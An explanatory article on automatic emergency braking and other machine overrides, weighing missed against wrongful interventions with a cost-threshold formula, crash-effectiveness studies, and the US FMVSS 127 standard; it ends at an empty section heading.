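# When automatic systems wrongly override people: costs and accountability

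## What are the two ways an override can go wrong, and how can they be weighed?

An automatic override is an action that a machine takes against, or in place of, what a person is doing. For example, automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not braked, or not hard enough. Similarly, flight software can push an aircraft's nose down while the pilot pulls up, a hospital's ordering system can refuse a prescription, and a bank's software can decline a payment. These systems can prevent harm, but they sometimes act wrongly, and regulators, manufacturers and courts have had to decide how much error to tolerate and who is responsible for it.

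Joanna Peyrache was driving her Peugeot 208 at 120 km/h on the A40 motorway near Lyon when, by her account in The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, the car braked violently to a standstill. The day was clear and dry, and no car was ahead of her or alongside. The vehicle behind ran into hers, and several people were injured, none seriously. Nobody has established why the car braked. The gendarmes asked for a technical appraisal, but the prosecutor's office declined. Peugeot's parent company, Stellantis, said its emergency braking works only when the driver fails to see a hazard. Such events are popularly called "phantom braking". Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026), which dates the crash to April 2025, reports that repeated complaints of this kind have led several EU member states to investigate.

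### Missed and wrongful interventions

In a missed intervention, the machine fails to act when it should, as when a car drives on into a stationary lorry. In a wrongful intervention, the machine acts when it should not, as when a car stops when nothing is in its way. Statisticians would call the first a false negative and the second a false positive.

Whether a system should have intervened is a matter of judgement. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished false alarms, which correspond to no threat, from unnecessary alarms, where the algorithm registers a hazard but the driver does not. A car that brakes for an overhead gantry has raised a false alarm. If it brakes for a turning vehicle that the driver can see will leave the lane in time, it has reacted to something real, and the driver and the engineer may never agree on whether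 it made an error. Both are wrongful interventions if a careful driver would not have braked.

How much harm an error does depends on what the machine does when it acts. It may only warn, which leaves the decision with the person. It may add an action the person has left out, as AEB does. It may block an action the person is taking, for instance by stiffening the steering wheel when a driver starts to pull out in front of a faster car. A machine that adds or blocks an action may or may not let the person overrule it. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls a design that lets the driver overrule the machine "soft protection" and one that does not "hard protection". A hard stop is a block that the person cannot get past on the spot.

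Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out the probabilities for a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking ahead. An automatic brake prevents the crash if the computer recognises both that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is doing nothing. If failures to recognise each are independent, the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities of recognition. For a warning, that product is also multiplied by the chance that the driver responds to it. If drivers responded in time to seven warnings in ten, warnings would prevent 70% of the crashes that the brake would.

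A warning and an automatic brake, however, are equally likely to intervene wrongly. For both, the chance is the probability that the computer classifies a safe scene as unsafe, times the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking. Replacing a warning with a brake therefore makes each mistake worse but no more frequent, since a needless beep annoys the driver, while a needless emergency stop risks a collision from behind. Similarly, hard and soft blocks on a lane change err equally often. The hard block prevents more crashes, but a driver can push through a soft block when it is wrong.

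Drivers seem more willing to let a machine act for them than to let it block them, even when the machine is right. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a hard block on a lane change, although it prevented more crashes than a warning did. The experimenters assumed an error-free computer, so this reluctance cannot have come from experience of wrongful blocks. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

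### Why reducing one error increases the other

Sensors do not always distinguish real dangers from things that resemble them. The Connexion reports that manufacturers acknowledge braking systems can mistake debris, reflections or gantries for obstacles.

Suppose the software estimates, for every scene, the probability p that a collision is coming. Real emergencies mostly get high estimates and harmless scenes mostly get low ones, but some overlap. A stopped car half hidden by glare may get the same estimate as a metal plate in the road. The intervention threshold is the value of p at which the system acts. If it is low enough for the system to brake for the car, the system also brakes for the plate. Raising it prevents the needless braking, but then the system doesn't brake for the car either, and the vehicle hits it. With the same sensors and software, an engineer can reduce one kind of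 error only by accepting more of the other.

Waiting helps somewhat, because the evidence improves as the car gets closer. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that delay suits automatic braking better than a warning, since a late warning leaves the driver little time to respond. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, notes that earlier alerts give drivers more time but are more often unnecessary.

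Inagaki and Sheridan say engineers by nature allow more false alarms than missed detections. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, describe the opposite practice for automatic emergency braking. They write that carmakers tune it for an extremely low rate of false positives and accept a much higher rate of misses, because abrupt braking is itself dangerous. The two observations are compatible if false alarms do little harm and needless emergency stops do more, in which case a threshold that suits alarms may be wrong for braking.

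### The cost rule

That intuition has a simple formula behind it. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that a correct act averts, and C the harm that a wrongful act does. Acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, so the machine should act when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Moving the terms in p to the left gives p(B + C) > C, and so the threshold is

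p* = C / (B + C).

If both errors are equally harmful, p* is 50%, and the machine should act when danger is more likely than not. If a correct override prevents nine times as much harm as a wrongful one causes, p* falls to 10%. Because p* depends only on the ratio of B to C, it can be set without knowing the exact value of either.

Doctors have used this rule for decades to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same expression, with H in place of C.

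In computer science, Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) shows that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $50 purchase, refusing instead of approving leaves the bank $70 better off if the payment is fraudulent (B) and $21 worse off if it is legitimate (C), so the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud passes 23%. For a $1,000 purchase, B is $1,020 and C is $40, and the threshold drops to about 4%, where the bank would turn away 24 honest customers for every fraudulent one.

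B is the harm averted compared with what would have happened had the machine not intervened, so it is close to zero if the driver was about to brake anyway. The expected-value test in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* therefore requires the human's miss and false-alarm rates as well as the machine's. The calculation must also include C. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, built a deliberately simple safety case for an automatic brake that leaves out wrongful stops: with fewer than one obstacle per 100 km and a chance of missing it below one in 1,000, the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. On their imaginary one-way road with no traffic behind, it is correct that false detections might leave the car "functionally useless, but never unsafe". But setting C to zero also sets p*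 to zero, so a car that brakes at every shadow would pass the expected-value test.

### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. In 100,000 km of driving, a car meets 1 real emergency and 1,000 harmless scenes that look a little like emergencies. Its automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes in 95% of the emergencies and 1% of the harmless scenes. On average, it makes 0.95 correct stops and 10 wrongful ones, so about 91% of its interventions are wrongful.

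The product sounds broken, even though its detector is right 95% of the time in emergencies and 99% of the time in ambiguous scenes. The share of wrongful stops is high because emergencies are rare. With a thousand harmless scenes for every dangerous one, a 1% error rate produces about ten wrongful stops for each emergency.

Now suppose that a correct stop averts $100,000 of harm on average and a wrongful one causes $500, since most wrongful stops only frighten people. The system then averts $95,000 of harm and causes $5,000. The threshold p* is 500/100,500, or about 0.5%, so braking is worthwhile if it has at least a one in 200 chance of being right. An average intervention by this car has about a 9% chance of being right, far above the threshold.

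To judge whether the threshold is in the right place, one has to look at the interventions that a change of setting would add or remove, rather than at the average. The table compares the car above with two alternatives, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught | Ambiguous scenes with a wrongful stop | Wrongful share of all stops | Harm averted | Harm caused | Net harm averted |
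|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 56% | $80,000 | $500 | $79,500 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 91% | $95,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 98% | $99,000 | $25,000 | $74,000 |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds about nine stops, of which roughly one in 60 is right. That is better than the break-even rate of one in 200, so the change is worthwhile. Going from middle to low adds 40 more, of which only one in 1,000 is right. The low setting is therefore the worst of the three, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it averts far more harm than it causes.

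### Costs that the formula misses

C depends on speed and traffic. A wrongful stop at walking pace on an empty street does almost no harm. On a busy motorway the average harm might be, say, $20,000. Ten wrongful stops would then do $200,000 of harm, p* would rise to 17%, and only the high threshold of the three settings in the table would still be worth having. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AEB systems of the time acted only when the car was moving slowly, because false positives are much more dangerous at speed. Ms Peyrache's complaint, however, concerns a stop from 120 km/h.

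The person's ability to overrule the machine also matters. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas, it noted that drivers who complained had typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the deceleration, and that the cars had not come to a complete stop (NHTSA, 2026). C was therefore much lower for them than for Ms Peyrache. Engineers can lower it further. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose braking earlier and more gently, so that a mistake neither jolts the driver nor surprises the one behind. They argue that the system could then use a lower threshold and have fewer misses.

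The formula also adds up harms regardless of who bears them. A correct stop protects the people in the car and whoever is in front of it, while a wrongful stop endangers whoever is behind, especially motorcyclists, according to Caradisiac's *Les freinages fantômes*. A rider behind a phantom-braking car bears part of C and gets little of that car's B. Whoever sets the threshold will tend to count the losses that they bear themselves. In Elkan's table, for example, the $20 is what an annoyed customer costs the bank, and it leaves out the harm to a customer whom the refusal strands at a petrol station.

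Harm from wrongful stops is easier to observe than the crashes AEB prevents. A prevented crash leaves no wreck and often no report, and the driver may believe that they would have stopped in time, whereas a wrongful stop that ends in a collision has an identifiable victim. The driver in the example, at 15,000 km a year, would experience ten wrongful stops and perhaps one rescue in under seven years. Ms Peyrache's appeal for testimony drew more than 600 responses. They are evidence that the problem exists, but nobody can collect comparable accounts from people whom the brakes saved, so the number of responses is of little use in comparing wrongful stops with rescues.

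Blame follows a similar pattern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a back-up driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and a back-up machine wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, the machine's rating for blame and causal responsibility was about 83 out of 100, based on the regression for the first study, which had 786 participants. When a human was heading for the pedestrian and a back-up machine failed to swerve away, the machine's side scored 53. The same failure scored 68 when both drivers were machines, so some of the leniency comes from having a human to blame. A manufacturer that responded only to blame would set its thresholds for overriding too high. These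 ratings describe how people react, which doesn't settle how they ought to react.

Finally, people respond to wrongful stops by switching the system off. A driver in The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* says that she turns off emergency braking every time she uses her car. A former car tester told Autotouring, a Luxembourg magazine, that he had disabled his because it would otherwise have braked a dozen times for no reason. If one driver in ten in the illustrative example switched the system off, the loss would average $9,000 per 100,000 km across all the cars, nearly twice the direct harm of the wrongful stops. Jones notes that frequent unnecessary alerts also reduce trust, which makes the alerts that matter less effective.

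Japanese regulators worried that drivers would trust automatic braking too much and stop paying attention. Inagaki reports that this concern led to a decision to let early systems soften collisions but not prevent them. He doubted that the concern applied to a device that works for a few seconds in an emergency, since a driver gains nothing in those seconds by leaving the braking to the car.

### Should harm that the machine causes count for more?

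B and C could in principle include all of these costs. A deeper objection is that a dollar of harm the machine causes should not count the same as a dollar of harm it fails to prevent. Moral philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

One argument for the distinction is that a wrong override can endanger people who were safe, as the driver behind Ms Peyrache was until her car stopped. Someone whom AEB fails to save was already in danger, from a driver's inattention or a child's dash into the road. Most people think that a person has a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be rescued, which is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save two others. Another argument is that a wrong override takes authority over the car away from a driver who is watching an empty road and driving correctly. When the machine fails to act, responsibility stays with the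 driver, where traffic law has traditionally put it. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires every driver to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances.

Multiplying C by a weight w greater than 1 counts the harm an override causes more heavily than the harm it averts, and gives p* = wC/(B + wC). Djulbegovic and colleagues add a similar weight to the medical rule for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than those of the disease. In the illustrative example, the middle setting does net good until the weight reaches 19, but a much smaller weight changes the choice of setting. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids $4,500 of caused harm and gives up $15,000 of averted harm. Anyone who weights caused harm more than about 3.3 times as heavily as averted harm should therefore prefer the high threshold, and should accept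 that the car will miss 20 emergencies in 100 instead of 5.

The reply is that an engineer who raises the threshold bears more responsibility for those extra 15 injuries than a bystander who declines to help. The engineer sets the threshold for a whole fleet in advance, knowing roughly how many people each value will injure and how, and choosing a higher value is as much a decision as choosing a lower one. Road users also don't know beforehand whether they would be the pedestrian in front or the driver behind, so they have reason to want the setting with the least total harm. On that view, a weight above 1 only causes more injuries. The surgeon's case is different because the surgeon picks a particular person to sacrifice.

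This reply seems strong when the same people share both risks, as most car drivers roughly do. It is weaker for motorcyclists, who are exposed to other people's wrongful stops and cannot count on a matching share of the benefit. It also does little to answer the complaint about authority, which a driver could make even if nobody were hurt. In the medical version, the patient chooses the weight and lives with both outcomes, whereas on the road a manufacturer or regulator chooses it for everyone. Some of the intuition for a heavy weight probably comes from ordinary consequences that a narrow estimate of C leaves out, such as fear, lost trust and drivers switching the system off. Those belong in C, and an engineer who includes them there should not count them again in w.

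## How do automatic brakes err, and how does the harm compare with the benefit?

The cost rule needs figures for B, the harm a correct stop prevents, and C, the harm a wrongful stop causes. Researchers have measured fairly well how many crashes AEB prevents, but they know much less about wrongful stops, because crash records rarely show whether a car braked by itself.

### From detection to braking

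Most AEB systems scan the road with a forward-facing camera, a radar or both. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that the camera helps identify vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while the radar measures how far away they are and how fast the gap is closing. When a system has both, software combines their readings, a process called sensor fusion. Detection by both sensors is stronger evidence of an object than detection by only one.

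A single reading shows where an object is but not necessarily where it is going, so the software also has to track each object from one reading to the next. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup brake for automated vehicles that does this using lidar, a laser scanner. The software groups neighbouring laser points into objects, matches them with the objects in the previous scan, and estimates their motion from the change. In the paper's simulation of an object crossing the road, the lidar makes ten scans a second, and the brake has no usable speed for the object during the first two. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost three metres in that time.

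Next the software calculates the time to collision, which in its simplest form is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car doing 72 km/h (20 m/s) that is 40 metres from a stationary lorry has two seconds left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that AEB systems in 2018 typically began braking with one to two seconds left. They also pointed out that if a car doing 10 m/s follows one doing 9.99 m/s, the time to collision stays above two seconds until the gap is two centimetres. The calculation leaves out what would happen if the car in front braked.

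Most systems respond in stages, starting with a warning. For *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), Betschinske and Peters built a simplified system with thresholds from a 2009 commercial one. It brakes partially when a collision is less than 1.6 seconds away and fully when it is less than 0.6 seconds away, provided the system has predicted the collision continuously for 0.3 seconds. In many cars the driver can overrule the brakes by steering or pressing the accelerator. If the driver doesn't, the system keeps recalculating and may release the brakes if the vehicle ahead moves off.

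These times limit what the brakes can achieve. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. With T seconds left, a stationary obstacle is vT away, so the car stops in time only if v is below 2aT. If the car brakes hard, at 7.5 m/s², starting 1.6 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, the limit is 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. If it starts at 0.6 seconds, the limit is about 32 km/h. A car doing 120 km/h that brakes equally hard from 1.6 seconds still hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h, but by then it has lost nearly three quarters of its kinetic energy.

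### Ghosts, bends and early braking

Automatic brakes sometimes respond to hazards that do not exist. Metal reflects radar strongly, and many car radars measure height poorly, so a steel plate in the road, the underside of a bridge and the back of a stopped lorry can all produce much the same reading. Engineers have often made the software discount stationary radar readings that the camera does not confirm. This prevents many stops for bridges, but it also makes the car more likely to hit a stationary lorry that the camera fails to recognise. Cameras can also lead the software to detect vehicles that are not there. Vision software has long used the dark patch under a car to find vehicles, and a hard-edged shadow across the road can resemble it.

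A second sensor reduces false alarms only if it can prevent braking triggered by the first. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms drop to one in 10,000, but misses rise to nearly 10%. If either sensor can trigger the brakes alone, misses drop to 0.25%, but false alarms double to about 2%. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) discuss automated vehicles in which a separate safety channel can stop the car on its own. They note that when this channel detects an object that isn't there, the harsh stop makes the vehicle less safe.

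Cars also brake wrongly when the software puts a real object in the wrong place. A knock to the bumper or a replaced windscreen can leave a sensor slightly misaligned. At 100 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object sideways by 1.7 metres, about half a lane, which may be enough for the software to treat a car in the next lane as if it were straight ahead.

Bends have a similar effect even when the sensor is perfectly aimed. Over a distance d, a road with a bend of radius R curves about d²/2R away from a straight line. At 50 km/h a car travels 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, and over that distance a bend with a 100-metre radius shifts the road sideways by about 2.4 metres. A car parked at the outer kerb can therefore be straight ahead and close enough to trigger the brakes, even though the driver is about to steer past it. Software can predict a curved path from the steering angle, but on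 the way into a bend the driver may not have turned the wheel yet.

Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the route that an automated vehicle has already planned. They compute the strip of road that the vehicle's body will sweep and ignore everything outside it. They compared this strip with two cruder shapes in simulations at up to 30 km/h, with a post on the strip's outer edge. With a parallelogram, the system registered the post every time but often too late, and the car hit it in 36% of runs. With a strip traced from the two rear corners, the system failed to register the post in 58% of runs. With the full swept strip, the car never hit the post. Every run was a collision course, so the test measured only missed interventions, not how often each shape would have made the car stop for a vehicle parked beside the bend. An ordinary car cannot use the method directly, because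 its braking system has no access to the route the driver intends to take.

Often the system detects and locates an object correctly but brakes unnecessarily, as when a turning vehicle will leave the lane in time. Better sensors would not prevent this, since the measurements are already correct. The software would need to predict both drivers' actions better or wait longer before braking, but waiting longer would make it brake too late in some real emergencies.

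### Late and hard, or early and gentle

Carmakers have kept wrongful stops rare mainly by making cars wait for better evidence before braking. But a car that brakes later has to brake harder, which makes each mistaken stop more dangerous. That danger is a reason to require even stronger evidence.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose earlier and gentler braking to break this circle. Their system uses distance instead of time to collision. It computes the smallest gap at which the car could still stop safely if the car in front braked as hard as possible. When the gap is smaller than that, the car brakes, lightly at first and then harder, until the gap is safe again, the car has stopped, or the driver switches the system off.

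Braking in error does less harm if the braking builds up gradually. In an invented example, a car that brakes for two seconds for an obstacle that isn't there loses about 7 km/h if its braking increases by 1 m/s² every second. If it brakes at a full 7.5 m/s² for the same two seconds, it loses 54 km/h, and the driver behind has far less chance of reacting in time.

The drawback is that such a system would brake too often. Suppose two cars are doing 100 km/h, the one in front could brake at 8 m/s², and the system assumes the one behind will brake at only 4 m/s². Their stopping distances are about 48 and 96 metres, so the safe gap is 48 metres, before any allowance for reaction time or the gradual build-up of braking. Many motorway drivers follow more closely than that, so their cars would brake repeatedly to guard against hard braking that the car in front could do but almost never does. Each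 intervention would be mild, but together they might lead many drivers to turn the system off.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect that most drivers would not mind, just as most do not notice electronic stability control, which reduces skidding. The comparison seems optimistic, because drivers follow closely much more often than they skid. They also calculate that the system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but this assumes that it fails in fewer than one dangerous situation in 100.

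Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has become nearly universal on new American cars. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 20 carmakers have met a 2016 pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The pledge set a low standard. In tests at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), the brakes had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, and since 2024 IIHS has tested them at higher speeds, with a motorcycle and a lorry trailer among the targets.

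### Judging which stops were wrongful

Engineers can count wrongful stops by driving test cars on public roads, recording every activation and having people judge the recordings. Betschinske and Peters note that these judgements depend on what a "required" intervention means. It may mean that the driver would expect the intervention, that the situation is dangerous by some objective measure, or that a collision would have happened without it. If a car brakes for a cyclist whom the driver would have passed with 20 centimetres to spare, the braking was probably required under the second definition but not the third.

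Betschinske and Peters ran their simplified system on drone recordings of nearly 59,000 km of ordinary driving and noted each moment at which it would have braked. They then applied a fixed rule to judge each activation. They moved the other road user exactly as the drone recorded, and the car along its own recorded path at constant acceleration, as if the driver had never reacted. If the two touched, the activation was classed as right. After setting aside incomplete and faulty recordings, they had 204 activations, of which 36 were right and 168 wrong under this rule.

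This is more informative about where errors come from than about the error rate of cars on sale, since the system was deliberately crude. The drone recordings gave the system the position of everything on the road, so it had almost no chance to brake for something that wasn't there. Nearly all the wrong activations must have come from bad predictions about real road users. Of the 250 activations with complete recordings, 235 happened at intersections and roundabouts, which made up only 3% of the distance, and none happened in 36,000 km of motorway driving. Bad predictions about other vehicles cannot explain a stop on an empty motorway like the one Ms Peyrache describes.

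Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged the same recordings. They all gave the same overall answer for 73% of the activations, and on average they differed less from the rule than from one another. But at least one of them did not endorse 21 of the 36 "right" activations, and in 18 of those the driver could have avoided the collision by braking very slightly more or accelerating slightly less. At least one of them also hesitated over 15 of the "wrong" activations, all of them close passes. Depending on which doubts one accepts, between 15 and 51 of the 204 activations (7% to 25%) were right.

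Even the 36 "right" activations might not have prevented any collisions. The recorded vehicles did not touch in any of these cases, so the human drivers avoided each collision without help, and B was close to zero.

In a simulation, by contrast, researchers can run the same scene with and without the brake. Pan and colleagues did this 200,000 times for a small target, about the size of a pedestrian, crossing in front of a vehicle at 3 to 30 km/h. Their brake failed to act in 24.2% of the avoidable collisions and acted in 1.12% of the harmless encounters (799 of 71,497). They accept so many misses because the vehicle's main driving system should deal with most crossings. In another 200,000 runs, in which a car ahead braked, the automatic brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. It also acted in 4 of the 18 harmless runs (22%), but Pan and colleagues call this sample small. The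 true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

They also report that 97% of the brake's interventions in the crossing runs were right, excluding unavoidable collisions. That figure depends on the mix of scenes, and the simulation had about two harmless encounters for every avoidable collision. With a thousand harmless scenes for each emergency, as in the earlier illustrative example, the same error rates would make about 94% of interventions wrong. Pan and colleagues add that no intervention caused a collision, but each run contained only one other road user, so there was no following vehicle to hit the car from behind.

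### Why complaints do not give a rate

Drivers' complaints describe events on real roads, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them because they provide neither the total number of wrongful stops nor the distance driven. If drivers report one wrongful stop in ten, 600 reports represent 6,000 stops, but if they report one in a thousand, the total is 600,000. The proportion changes with news coverage and with how easy it is to complain, so reports can multiply after an appeal for testimony even though the cars behave as before. A popular model will also attract more complaints than a rare one with identical brakes, and some drivers will report a stop as groundless because they never saw the hazard. Complaints are more useful for showing investigators where to look, for example when many owners of one model describe stops under bridges.

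### How many crashes AEB prevents

Most of the recent American evidence on the benefit comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together carmakers and NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the carmakers supply vehicle data, the government pays, and all partners must agree before any analysis goes ahead, so a carmaker could presumably block a study it disliked. PARTS also pools its results so that they do not identify manufacturers.

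PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval: 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

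The analysts did not know how far each car had been driven, so they divided the number of times cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front by the number of times other vehicles hit them from behind, which they assumed AEB does not affect. They calculated the same ratio for cars without AEB and compared the two, adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the weather. For example, in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front 6,104 times and were hit from behind 25,925 times, a ratio of 0.235. For cars without AEB, the counts were 5,213 and 10,502, a ratio of 0.496. The ratio is 53% lower with AEB, or 48% lower after adjustment for model year, state and a few other factors.

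This method could hide the harm from wrongful braking. If wrongful braking caused more drivers to run into the backs of cars with AEB, the number that the analysts divide by would grow, and AEB would appear more effective. For example, a system that prevented no crashes but doubled the number of times its cars were hit from behind would appear 50% effective.

An IIHS study of pickup trucks did not have this weakness, because it counted crashes per registered vehicle per year. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that AEB cut the rate at which pickups ran into other vehicles by 43%, not far from the PARTS figure.

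The 49% includes the effect of collision warnings, since every car with AEB in the PARTS study also had one, and the warnings must have prevented some crashes by themselves. On the other hand, PARTS knew only which cars had left the factory with AEB, and some drivers had presumably turned it off. Some of the crashes that still happen are missed interventions, but in others the system was off, or it braked but could not stop the car in time. Police reports do not separate these cases.

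The smaller reduction in serious and fatal crashes fits the speed arithmetic above, since such crashes tend to happen at speeds too high for late braking to stop the car in time. Cars with pedestrian AEB had only 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles. An earlier PARTS analysis, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, put this figure at 9%. It also found that the reduction in front-to-rear crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Better sensors could explain the improvement, but so could lower intervention thresholds, which would also have increased wrongful stops.

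The most recent study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which AEB may work less well. Among about 495,000 cars that had run into the vehicle in front, those with AEB were more common than expected on bends, on ice and snow, and among older drivers. The earlier analysis also found a smaller reduction for drivers aged 75 and over (35%) than for those under 25 (52%). On ice the tyres cannot grip well enough to brake as hard as the software commands, and on bends the software may detect an obstacle too late. PARTS warns that these are only associations, since cars with AEB may, for example, be more common in snowy regions.

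### Are cars with AEB hit from behind more often?

PARTS used its mileage study to check the main method's assumption that AEB does not affect how often a vehicle is struck from behind. Carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups of model years 2018 to 2023, so the analysts could calculate crashes per mile. Vehicles with AEB ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often, which is close to the main method's estimate. They were struck from behind 6% less often, with a confidence interval of 1% to 10%. When the analysts modelled each vehicle individually, the interval was wider, ranging from a 14% reduction to a 3% increase.

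If wrongful braking often caused collisions, one would expect the opposite. The same data give a rough upper limit on the harm. Cars without AEB ran into the vehicle in front about 0.22 times per million miles, and AEB halves this, preventing about 0.11 crashes. Other vehicles ran into cars without AEB from behind about 0.44 times per million miles. A 3% increase in that rate, the unfavourable end of the wider interval, would add about 0.013 crashes. Even then, AEB would prevent about eight crashes for every one it added.

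This limit applies only to the net effect on rear strikes. Cars with AEB may have fewer rear strikes for other reasons, such as the collision warning prompting drivers to brake sooner and more smoothly. If the warning cut rear strikes by 5%, wrongful braking could add 8% and the total would rise by only 3%. AEB would then prevent only about three crashes for each one its mistakes caused. That would still be a clear net benefit, although the ratio doesn't account for how severe the injuries are.

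The average could also hide a problem with one car model. If a fault doubled the rear strikes of a model that made up 2% of the fleet, the overall rate would rise by only 2%, too little for this study to detect. PARTS's injury study counted rear strikes only in two-vehicle crashes. If the mileage study did the same, it left out motorway pile-ups and motorcyclists who swerve and fall without touching the car. Police reports also don't record stops that only frighten people or lead them to turn off the system.

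The benefit of AEB in front-to-rear crashes is therefore known to within several percentage points. For crashes caused by wrongful braking, there is only this rough limit, which covers two types of vehicle, and the public crash data contain no count of wrongful stops. PARTS suggests that the telematics some cars use to report mileage could also show how often safety systems are in use and how often they act. That would give the number of stops, but people would still have to decide which were wrongful, and the three judges in Betschinske and Peters's test disagreed on about one activation in four.

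## How have rule-makers weighed missed braking against wrongful braking?

Regulators have had to set standards for AEB without knowing how much harm wrongful braking does. US regulators could not wait for better data because Congress ordered a rule in November 2021 requiring AEB on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which contains the standard, FMVSS 127, and the agency's reasons for it. The standard covers new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029, or a year later if they are small.

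### What FMVSS 127 demands

The main requirement is that the car must not touch the target. On a test track, the car approaches either a dummy vehicle, which may be stationary, slower or braking, or a pedestrian mannequin, in daylight or in the dark. In one test, other vehicles hide the mannequin until late. The car must avoid contact from up to 80 km/h (50 mph) on its own, and from up to 100 km/h (62 mph) when a robot presses the brake pedal too lightly. It must succeed on every run. Many companies wanted a pass mark such as five runs out of seven, but NHTSA replied that this suits new technology, whereas AEB is mature and track conditions are close to ideal.

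The no-contact requirement affects how early a car must brake. NHTSA calculated that a car travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) must start braking 37 metres from a stationary vehicle, which is 1.66 seconds before impact. The 2009 thresholds that Betschinske and Peters used delay full braking until 0.6 seconds before impact. A manufacturer whose cars still brake that late would have to make them brake hard about a second sooner, when the evidence of an impending collision is weaker.

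Above the tested speeds, AEB must still brake, at up to 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians, but it doesn't have to prevent the collision. In NHTSA's example, a car with sensors just good enough to pass the 80 km/h (50 mph) test approaches a stationary vehicle at 90 mph. Braking slows the car to 74 mph before it hits the vehicle, which cuts the chance of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%.

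Honda objected that distant objects cover fewer pixels in the camera image and that small errors in combining camera and radar data grow with distance, so cars would misidentify more objects at high speed. NHTSA answered that several cars on sale already had automatic emergency braking that works above 90 mph, such as the 2022 Toyota Prius Prime, whose limit is 112 mph. NHTSA took these limits from owners' manuals, which show that the systems can operate at high speed but not how often they brake unnecessarily.

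### Two tests for wrongful braking

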